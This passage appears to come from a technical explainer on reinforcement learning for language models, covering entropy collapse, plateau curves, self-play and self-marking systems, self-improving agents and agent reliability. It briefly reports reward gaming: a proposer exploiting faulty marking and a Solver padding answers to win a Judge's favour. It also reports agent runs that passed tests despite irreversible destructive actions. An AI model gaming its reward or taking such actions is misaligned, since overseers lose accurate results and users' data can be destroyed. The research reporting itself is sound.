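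The formula describes a pattern but doesn't prove that entropy alone sets the limit. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, which made eight updates from each batch of attempts, with a version that made only one. Entropy collapsed almost identically in both, but the eight-update version averaged 45.5% on six maths tests and the one-update version averaged 50.1%. Two runs can therefore both end with almost no entropy but have different final scores. The formula can fit both only if a or b changes with the training method, so b − a is not a fixed limit of the base model.

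### Paying the model to stay uncertain

The oldest remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the quantity that training maximises:

J = expected reward + βH

β is hard to choose. Entropy still collapses if it is too small, but if it is too large, the model can do well by spreading probability over tokens that make no sense. The pressure towards collapse also changes during training, so a value that works at step 50 may be wrong at step 400. Verma tried fixed values in two versions of the search agent and found none that kept entropy steady.

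Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with β at 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and the answers became much longer. The bonus still raised average accuracy from ordinary GRPO's 45.5% to 47.8%. But the added variety didn't help the model solve more AIME 2024 problems when it had 32 attempts at each. It solved 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for GRPO.

### Changing the limits on each update

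Other remedies change GRPO's clipping rule, which holds back rare tokens the most. Under the usual 20% limit, a good token at 80% can gain 16 percentage points in one round, but one at 1% can gain only 0.2. *Clip-higher*, part of a training method called DAPO, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. A token that starts at 1% and gains the maximum in every round reaches 6.2% after ten rounds with the 20% limit and 11.8% with the 28% limit.

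*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested each limit by removing it. Training on maths without the upper limit raised entropy, because rare tokens could gain probability faster. Removing the lower limit reduced entropy, because training could lower the probability of unsuccessful tokens further in a single round. The paper concludes that suitable limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus. In Verma's search agent, however, Clip-higher only delayed collapse.

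Rounding errors may explain some of these differences. Petrenko and colleagues show that storing the logarithms of probabilities in BF16, the 16-bit format that also made greedy answers hard to repeat, makes the ratio of new to old probability slightly too high on average. Good tokens then reach the upper limit too early and bad tokens reach the lower one too late, the opposite of Clip-higher's intended effect. The researchers used DAPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model to operate simulated apps. When they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, the model's entropy rose instead of collapsing. They suggest that some reported collapses came from limited numerical precision rather than the algorithms.

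Cui and colleagues took a more selective approach, targeting tokens whose probability and advantage were both unusually high, since these reduce entropy the most. One of their methods, *Clip-Cov*, leaves a few of these tokens out of the update. The other, *KL-Cov*, penalises changes to them using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In Verma's search agent, Clip-Cov acted on only about two tokens in 10,000.

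verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a widely used training program, gives Cui and colleagues' results. Averaged over seven maths tests, KL-Cov raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter model from GRPO's 38.6% to 40.6%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times higher.

### Controlling entropy during training

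Several methods from 2026 adjust themselves as entropy changes. Petrenko and colleagues' REPO subtracts a multiple of L from each token's advantage:

A′ = A − βL

Suppose β is 0.1 and the common first token and rare third token in the three-token model each have an advantage of +1. The correction lowers the first token's advantage to about 0.96 and raises the third's to about 1.16. A controller strengthens the correction when entropy is below its starting level and weakens it when entropy is above. A related method, ADAPO, instead moves the upper clipping limit between 20% and 32%.

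Chen and colleagues make the limits depend on each token's probability, allowing larger changes for rare tokens than for common ones. They also schedule how entropy changes during a run. One schedule raises it first to encourage exploration, then lowers it to make the answers more consistent. Another lets entropy fall to a fifth of its starting value, raises it again and repeats the cycle with a lower peak each time. They report better results than standard methods on several tests.

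Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

U is the total predicted increase in entropy and D is the total predicted decrease. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5, so the increases grow to 1.5, the decreases shrink to 1.5, and the two cancel.

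The table shows the results of Xu and colleagues' comparison. The first column of figures is average accuracy on six maths tests, on which the untrained model scored 21.2%. The second is pass@32 on AIME 2024.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
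| Clip-higher | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

OPEFO scored 6.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO, but 4.6 of those points came from making only one update per batch. This keeps training *on-policy*, so the model learns only from attempts by its current version. Petrenko and colleagues also got their best results from an on-policy method. After they improved the numerical precision, a model trained with RLOO, a simple algorithm with no explicit control of entropy, completed 79% of the standard test tasks with simulated apps and 71% of the harder ones.

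The extra 2.3 points from OPEFO's balancing are less certain. Xu and colleagues report that λ averaged only about 0.001 during training, a tiny correction. Fixing it at that value gave 49.8%, slightly below the result with no correction. The timing of changes to λ may matter more than its average size. Xu and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its scores on the same six tests, which makes all the figures somewhat higher than they would be on new problems.

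High entropy doesn't guarantee a good result. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on two model sizes and found that higher entropy didn't consistently mean higher accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early but still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with the larger model. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all its attempts then failed, so it had few successes to help it recover.

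Petrenko and colleagues found that a model's entropy throughout training predicted its test accuracy better than its final entropy did. This would explain how a run can end with low entropy and still do well, if the model found good solutions before its choices narrowed. The pattern they found was stronger for the simulated apps than for maths. They suspect that the Qwen models they used had already been trained heavily on maths, which would leave less to explore. The evidence is a correlation between runs that used different algorithms, so other differences between the algorithms could explain part of it.

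Verma's last version of the search agent shows how hard it is to measure the benefit. With Clip-Cov, entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 instead of collapsing, and accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750. But each set had only about 36 questions, so those gains amount to about three questions and two. When Verma used 500 questions per set, the scores at step 750 were 7 to 11 points lower than first measured.

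### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

Raising the temperature makes a collapsed model's samples more varied but doesn't restore the useful alternatives that training suppressed. Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways, with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the second way's probability rises to about 3%.

The temperature also affects every other token in the answer. Suppose the solution has 100 steps, and at a temperature of 1 the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It then completes all 100 correctly 37% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the chance of a mistake at each step rises from 1% to about 9%, and the model completes the solution correctly only about once in 14,000 attempts. So although it tries the second method 30 times as often, it succeeds with it far less often. A person could raise the temperature only at the choice of method,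 but would first have to know where in the answer that choice occurs.

Reinforcement learning can also undo the effect of a higher training temperature. A temperature of 2 halves every score, so if training doubles the scores, the original probabilities return. The higher temperature may delay the collapse, but the rewards still favour the common successful tokens and keep pushing the scores apart.

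### Does a plateau show the limit?

Developers want to know whether a run that is slowing down has more to gain. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to performance against computing power:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the amount of computation, and R(C) is the average share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

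Suppose a made-up run has R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour. Its curve reaches 40% at 4,000 GPU-hours, 52% at 16,000 and 57.6% at 64,000. The first fourfold increase in computation adds 12 points and the second adds less than six.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run trained a model with eight billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. The curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. They measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, with 16 attempts at each.

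The plateau depended on the training method. Calculating the model's final scores with 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the fitted plateau, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula that turns advantages into updates also changed the plateau substantially. The order of the problems and the way of normalising advantages mostly affected how quickly the model approached its plateau. The method that scores best in a short run may therefore not reach the highest plateau.

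The curve also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. New problems could raise the plateau, though systems that generate their own problems also plateau. A measures average success per attempt, so it doesn't show how many problems the model could solve given many attempts at each.

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues cautioned that fitted values like A don't establish a long-run ceiling. They found that a sigmoid and a curve that keeps rising with the logarithm of computation can both approximate part of the same run. With B = 1, the sigmoid reaches 33% of its total gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 67% at twice C_mid. Those three points also lie on a straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. At four times C_mid, the sigmoid reaches 80% and the line 83%, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could hide.

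Even a good fit can't rule out a later change, such as the late arrival of shortcuts in the letter-rewriting task.

### Forgetting earlier skills

A model that keeps training can lose old skills as it gains new ones, because the same weights serve both. This happens less when the model learns from its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. When the two methods did equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, measured on the new task.

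Suppose the earlier model, which picks strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, gets a new task that either Y or Z solves. If reinforcement learning removes X and keeps Y and Z in the same proportion, the KL divergence from the old probabilities is 0.69. If a teacher demonstrates only Z and the model learns to copy it every time, the divergence is 1.61. Both models do the new task perfectly, but the second is much further from the old model. On-policy learning tends to find solutions close to the old model because it can reinforce only what the model already produces. This closeness limits forgetting, so imitation can also cause little forgetting if the solutions it copies resemble the model's own.

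Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account, but they also show that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting. Reinforcement learning on maths problems improved maths scores for both their Qwen and Gemma models, but it lowered some scores on other subjects. On many of those tests, training on the same problems raised one model's score and lowered the other's. Imitation caused wider losses, especially for Gemma, which copied solutions written by a larger Qwen model. There were exceptions, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

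### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two new kinds of object. The networks learned the early tasks well, but by about the 2,000th they did no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

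Over time, many units in the networks stopped responding to any input, and the weights grew large, which slows further changes. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Unlike sampling, which randomizes the choice of the network's next action, this changes the network itself. They also found that a simulated walking robot trained by reinforcement learning lost plasticity, and that resetting units helped there too.

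These networks were far smaller than language models, and they trained on thousands of tasks in a row, unlike models in a typical RLVR run. Khatri and colleagues' model kept improving as predicted for 7,400 steps, so loss of plasticity did not stop it from learning within that run, but it trained on one fixed set of problems.

Petrenko and colleagues came closer to testing the problem in a language model. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on either competition maths or simulated apps, then switched it to the other. Whichever task came first, models trained on it with GRPO did badly on the second task, while those trained with DAPO or REPO started the second task with more entropy and learned it better. They attribute the difference to exploration, because the GRPO models no longer tried enough alternatives to find what worked. Damage to the network's ability to learn could also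 explain it, and the experiment did not separate the two. If reduced exploration is the whole cause, restoring variety should be enough to make the model trainable again, but a network with many inactive units would need changes to the units themselves.

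## Can a system that sets and marks its own tasks keep improving?

A model that trains on a fixed set of problems eventually has few left that it solves only some of the time. If it could write new problems as it improved and mark its own answers, it might never run out of such problems. Board-game programs have done something similar since 2017, and several groups have tried to repeat it with language models.

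### Why self-play worked for AlphaZero

AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and random weights in its network. It played against itself, learned from the games, and used the improved network to play the next ones. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. After nine hours and 44 million games of training, it won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

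For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. AlphaZero doesn't just play the most probable move. It first runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and in each one it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result in the simulations so far, P is the move's probability, and n is how often the search has tried it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c controls how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The search tries a probable move early, but keeps trying it only if the results are good.

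Chance enters in two places. At the start of each search in a training game, AlphaZero mixes random numbers into the network's probabilities for the current position:

P = 0.75p + 0.25η

Here p is the network's own probability for a move and η is a random share, with the shares of all legal moves adding up to 1. If the network gives a move 1% and its random share is 40%, P is about 11%, so the search explores a move it would otherwise have almost skipped. AlphaZero also picks some of its moves at random, with probability proportional to the number of simulations each received, so that its games differ.

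Suppose the search finds that the 1% move is excellent and spends 480 of its 800 simulations on it. AlphaZero then trains the network to give that move a probability of 60%. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln pₐ

where z is the final result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, πₐ is move a's share of the simulations, and pₐ is its probability under the network. The next search starts from better probabilities and can find better moves again. The search adds a great deal of strength. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it relied on the network alone.

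GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in one of its sampled attempts. AlphaZero can learn something from every position, even in a game it loses, because its search compares the possible moves. Its opponent is always as strong as it is, so the games never become too easy or too hard. The rules also determine the result of every game without error and with almost no computation.

Few tasks outside games offer all of this. A chess program can compute exactly what position follows each move, but an agent that emails a customer can't predict the reply with the same certainty. Unit tests and proof checkers can be reliable, but nothing similar exists for an essay or a business plan. Although AlphaZero could keep practising the same game, a language model that has mastered one set of problems needs different ones.

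Self-play can leave serious weaknesses even in a game. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. KataGo's games against itself had probably given it too little practice with the unusual positions the opponent created.

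### Language models that write their own problems

Self-play with language models usually involves a *proposer* that writes tasks, a *solver* that attempts them and a *verifier* that marks the attempts. One model can take several of these roles if it gets a different prompt for each.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to propose tasks and solve them, and Python to check the answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so that an input of 4 gives an output of 9. The solver may have to predict the 9, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

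The proposer earns a reward for tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible. If r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the reward is 1 − r, except that it is zero when all the attempts fail. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one it gets right four times earns 0.5. Very hard tasks often earn nothing, so the proposer's average reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

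The models practised only on programming tasks, with no human-written problems. This training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average maths score by 10.9 percentage points, and that of a version specialised in code by 15.2. Larger code models gained more. Their average score across maths and programming rose by 5.7 points with three billion parameters, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The models had already learned from a great deal of human text, so "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the problems used in this stage of training.

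*R-Zero* (2025) extends the idea to questions that Python can't mark. It makes two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repeating questions, is

1 − 2 |p − ½|

where p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them do.

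Both methods work at first, but Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) write in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that they often level off quickly and can even get worse with more training. This is partly because the marking can be wrong and, separately, because the new tasks can stop teaching the solver anything.

### How self-marking reinforces mistakes

When training treats the most common answer as correct, it can make a common mistake more common. Suppose R-Zero's Solver answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer six times and the right answer four times. The majority vote marks the wrong answer as correct, so GRPO gives each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22. After the update, the model makes the mistake more often and the next vote is more one-sided. Anyone who uses agreement between attempts to measure confidence would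 then see higher confidence in a wrong answer.

Such training can still raise a model's score for a while. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 70 of them correctly 70% of the time. It answers the other 30 correctly 30% of the time and otherwise repeats the same mistake. Its average score is 58%. With enough attempts at each question, the majority vote picks the right answer to the first 70 and the wrong answer to the other 30. Training on these labels pushes the score towards 70%, where it levels off, and the model loses the right answers it sometimes gave to the other 30. In real training, learning from one question also affects the answers to others, but the example shows how the same process can produce an early gain and a later plateau.

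In R-Zero, the labels became less reliable as the questions became harder. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round and 63% by the third, judged against a stronger model. The Challenger's reward probably made this worse. It is highest when only half of the Solver's answers agree, and a vote that close is often wrong. One of R-Zero's developers told VentureBeat that the problem is fundamental to this kind of training.

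*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two Qwen maths models trained repeatedly on automatically generated labels. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores, which the paper attributes to wrong labels accumulating.

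A proposer can also exploit bad marking. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes questions and solves them using a search engine. The proposer earns more when the solver fails, so it could raise its reward by writing questions whose supposed answers are wrong. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues start each question from an answer chosen in advance and keep the pages the proposer finds while writing it. The question is used in training only if the solver can give the chosen answer when shown those pages mixed with some irrelevant ones. During training, the solver has to find the information itself. The search engine and the list of answers both come from outside the model.

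### Why new tasks stop teaching anything

Even when Python checks every answer accurately, the proposer may run out of useful tasks. According to Wei Liu and colleagues, Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged. They argue that self-play stalls when each round adds data without adding structure that the solver can learn.

Liu and colleagues tested this with the three types of task from Absolute Zero, using epiplexity to estimate how much learnable structure the tasks had. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure, and tasks that asked for a program had much more than those that asked for an input or an output. The estimate rose with the size of the solver up to a point and then fell, which they attribute to memorisation. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable structure rose and fell sharply instead of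 growing steadily, the solver became less capable, and the proposer came to rely on a few kinds of problem.

Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement:

- **Unequal roles.** Writing and checking a task should be easier than solving it. For example, a proposer can multiply 101 by 103 in one step, but a solver that sees only 10,403 has to search for the factors. As the solver improves, the proposer and verifier have to improve with it, or the tasks become too easy.
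- **Growing capacity.** The model needs more parameters, or more time to think, as the tasks become more complex. Otherwise it may fail because it runs out of tokens, and the failure teaches it little.
- **Outside information.** The system should look for documents or other sources that suit its current abilities. A fixed collection isn't enough, because the model eventually learns what it has to offer.

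The experiments were small and none tested a system that met all three conditions, so they support the diagnosis better than the remedy. AlphaZero also gives reason to doubt that the last two conditions are always necessary. Its network stayed the same size during training and it received nothing from outside except the rules, yet it went from random play to beating the best programs. Search and a perfect verdict on each game made this improvement possible, although only within a fixed set of games. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity has not yet been well tested as a measure and that learnable structure isn't always useful for the task.

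There is better evidence that human examples make the tasks more varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 requests each and calculated how many distinct kinds of request each set amounted to. Without examples, the two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, amounted to about 12 and 11. When the prompts drew on a collection of 175 human-written requests, the figure rose to 29.

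Yu, Liang and colleagues tested the effect on training with R-Few, a version of R-Zero that uses a small number of human questions. The Challenger receives up to five of these questions before it writes a new one, and the Solver trains on both human and generated questions of medium difficulty. The table compares average scores on nine maths and general reasoning tests. SPICE generates questions and answers from documents, while General-Reasoner trains on a full set of 232,000 questions collected from the web.

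| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from an earlier paper, so small differences between them and the other scores may not mean much. Still, both sources of outside information helped. For the larger model, 5% of the human questions worked about as well as the full set. The R-Few paper claims only that the method delays the plateau.

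### Marking work that has no single right answer

Python can't mark an essay or a research summary. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed verifier with a Judge, a copy of the original model whose weights never change. A Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The Judge reads the same article and lists criteria for a good answer, such as particular dates or facts it should mention. The Solver sees only the task and has to find the information by searching. Because the Judge has read the article, it can mark the Solver's answer usefully even if it is no more capable than the Solver.

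After three rounds, the average score on eight tests of open-ended work rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B, and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on about 9,000 prepared prompts produced similar scores of 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0, respectively. Part of the first round's gain came from learning the format for using the search tool. The third round added the least for all three models, only 0.6 points for OLMo, so three rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would continue.

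Kwan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When they stopped training the Challenger after the first round, its tasks became too easy for the Solver, and Qwen3-8B gained only another 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 in the full system. Without a check on the tasks, the Challenger wrote generic ones that had little to do with the article, and the model's final score dropped to 37.4. Without a penalty for long answers, the Solver wrote longer ones because the Judge scored them higher, and the final score fell to 32.8. Both scores are below the 37.7 that the model achieved before training.

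The choice of model mattered more for writing the Judge's criteria than for applying them. Using a smaller or larger model to apply the criteria changed the average by at most 0.7 points, but using a four-billion-parameter model to write them lowered the average by 2.8 points. The criteria it wrote often left out specific facts from the article, so any answer on the right topic could pass.

Without such criteria, a model can be an unreliable judge. Yu, Mou and colleagues gave models 150 pairs of answers in which the worse answer had superficial appeal, such as greater length, neater formatting or a more confident tone. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, which is worse than guessing. With written criteria, both reached about 75%. A solver that trains against a judge like this can increase its reward more by changing its style than by improving the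 content.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without a judge altogether. A Proposer writes a question and a hint, and a Generator answers the question both with and without the hint. The Proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the Generator's view of its own unaided answer:

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ]

Here q is the question, h is the hint, and a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the unaided answer. δ is large if the hint makes those tokens much less probable. The Generator then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it can produce similar answers without one. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 points on AIME 2025, or about one and a half of its 30 problems.

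However, δ measures change, not improvement. A misleading hint can make a model abandon a better answer, and the Generator would then train to prefer the worse one. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding the half of the pairs with the largest δ, and they penalise long hints and repeated questions. They also prove that the Generator can approach the best possible policy, but the proof assumes that the remaining hinted answers are usually better. G-Zero doesn't check whether this is true for each question. G-Zero uses no documents or separate judge during training, but people chose the penalties and filters, and the model's knowledge still comes from its earlier training on human text.

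### Generating whole environments

The methods above mostly generate questions. In *SPADE* (Bo Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model instead wrote small interactive worlds in Python, each with its own rules and scoring. The same model then acted in them over many steps, for example by guessing a hidden word from feedback on its earlier guesses. The program calculates the reward, so Python again acts as the verifier, but here the model also wrote the scoring rules.

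SPADE finds environments that are hard but possible by comparing the agent's average reward with and without a hint from the designer. If the agent scores 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, the difference is 0.35. The difference is close to zero when an environment is too easy or impossible, because the hint makes little difference to the score. The designer's full reward combines this difference with a bonus for environments that the agent solves 40% to 60% of the time.

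Training on SPADE's generated games raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on about 400 hand-built environments instead raised it to 53.0. More than four fifths of SPADE's gain came from four sets of reasoning puzzles, the tests most similar to the games. Scores rose by 5.4 points on difficult science questions, 4.1 on programming and about one point on competition maths.

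The designer starts each environment from a passage in a collection of 15,000 maths and science documents, and it has a record of earlier environments that were useful to the agent. The table shows the results when Bo Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full system | 58.3 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
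| No training of the designer and no memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

Without the documents, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. A hundred of its environments were about as varied as four completely different ones, compared with 68 for the full system. The versions without documents or memory peaked at around step 111 and then declined, while the full system was still doing well late in its 400 steps. A fixed set of environments from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave less than half of the full system's gain.

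These scores come from the best stage of each run, chosen using the same eight tests, so they are probably somewhat too high. Only about a third of the full system's capacity for new environments went to ones of useful difficulty, even late in training. Bo Liu and colleagues note that the designer can't write environments more complex than its base model can express. People chose the six kinds of skill to practise and wrote the learning algorithm, which SPADE can't change.

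### Programs that revise programs

Some systems improve a program instead of a model's weights. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs for the same task. Gemini language models read some of the better ones and suggest changes, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Programs that score well join the collection and become starting points for further changes. Sampling provides the variation, as it does in reinforcement learning, but the system stores what worked as code.

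AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49. Tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The language models' weights stayed fixed throughout. The evaluator did too, so AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which people can write a reliable automatic score.

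The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2025, applies this kind of search to its own code. It starts with a simple programming agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it read and edit files. The agent studies records of its failures and modifies that software, and the system tests each new version on a set of programming problems. The system keeps weaker versions that still work, because an unpromising change sometimes leads to a better one later. After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test with several programming languages.

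The useful changes included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. The language model's weights, the test problems, and the rule for choosing which version to modify next all stayed the same. Bo Liu and colleagues argue that improving the software around a model ties the gains to that software instead of making the model more capable in general. Zhang and colleagues did find that their improved agents also worked better with other language models, but editing the software cannot supply knowledge or skill that none of these models has.

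### Does AI research now speed itself up?

The largest loop includes the companies that build these systems. If AI helps researchers make better AI, the next system may help them more. Whether this process can sustain itself depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, and each gain leads to another r times as large. With r = 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%. If r is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. Turing drew the same distinction between atomic piles below and above critical size.

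The feedback can be very weak. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which shortens the wait for the next model by at most 1%, and there is no reason to expect that model to find another saving of the same size. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback in AI research as a whole was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which in the example means that r is rising but still below 1.

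Companies' own figures for how much of their work AI does, such as those Anthropic publishes, can't settle the question. If AI instantly did 80% of the work on a new model and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the project would go only five times faster. If that 20% consisted of choosing what to study and checking the results, any further gain would have to come from speeding up those tasks. The share of work that AI does can also rise without any change in r, for example if models write a lot of code that does little to improve the next model.

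## How reliable is a system that samples its actions?

Training can succeed even if thousands of attempts fail, because a single success provides behavior to reinforce. A customer who asks an AI agent to change a flight usually gets one attempt, and the airline needs the agent to work for every customer. A success rate that is good enough for training may therefore be far too low for deployment.

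### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers use *pass@k* for the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of k attempts, which can only rise or stay level as k grows. They use *pass^k* for the share it completes in all k attempts, which can only fall or stay level.

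Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and averaging

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 80%.

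Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that completes each task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. People can learn not to give the second agent the task it fails, but they have to check everything the first agent does.

### When one task has many steps

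The same multiplication applies to a single task whose steps all have to succeed. If each of eight steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 43% of the time. For a 100-step task to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

An agent that notices its errors does much better. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and d the chance that the agent notices an error, undoes it and tries the step again. Each try then ends in success, in an unnoticed error, or in another try, and the chance that the step eventually succeeds is

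(1 − e) / (1 − ed)

With e at 10% and d at 90%, the chance of getting each step right is 98.9%. The chance of getting through eight steps rises from 43% to 92%, and through 100 steps from one in 38,000 to about one in three. This takes only about 10% more tries. The formula assumes that the agent can undo its errors, which is rarely possible after it has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file. It also assumes that a second try is independent of the first, so retrying doesn't help an agent that misreads the instructions in the same way each time.

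Current agents seem to be bad at noticing their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and scientific work, and had people mark the first mistake in each. It concludes that the first mistake determines the run's outcome and that today's models can't locate it. Some runs that passed the tests also included irreversible destructive actions.

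Success falls steeply as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest tasks in one simulated environment, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Both models are from 2025. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

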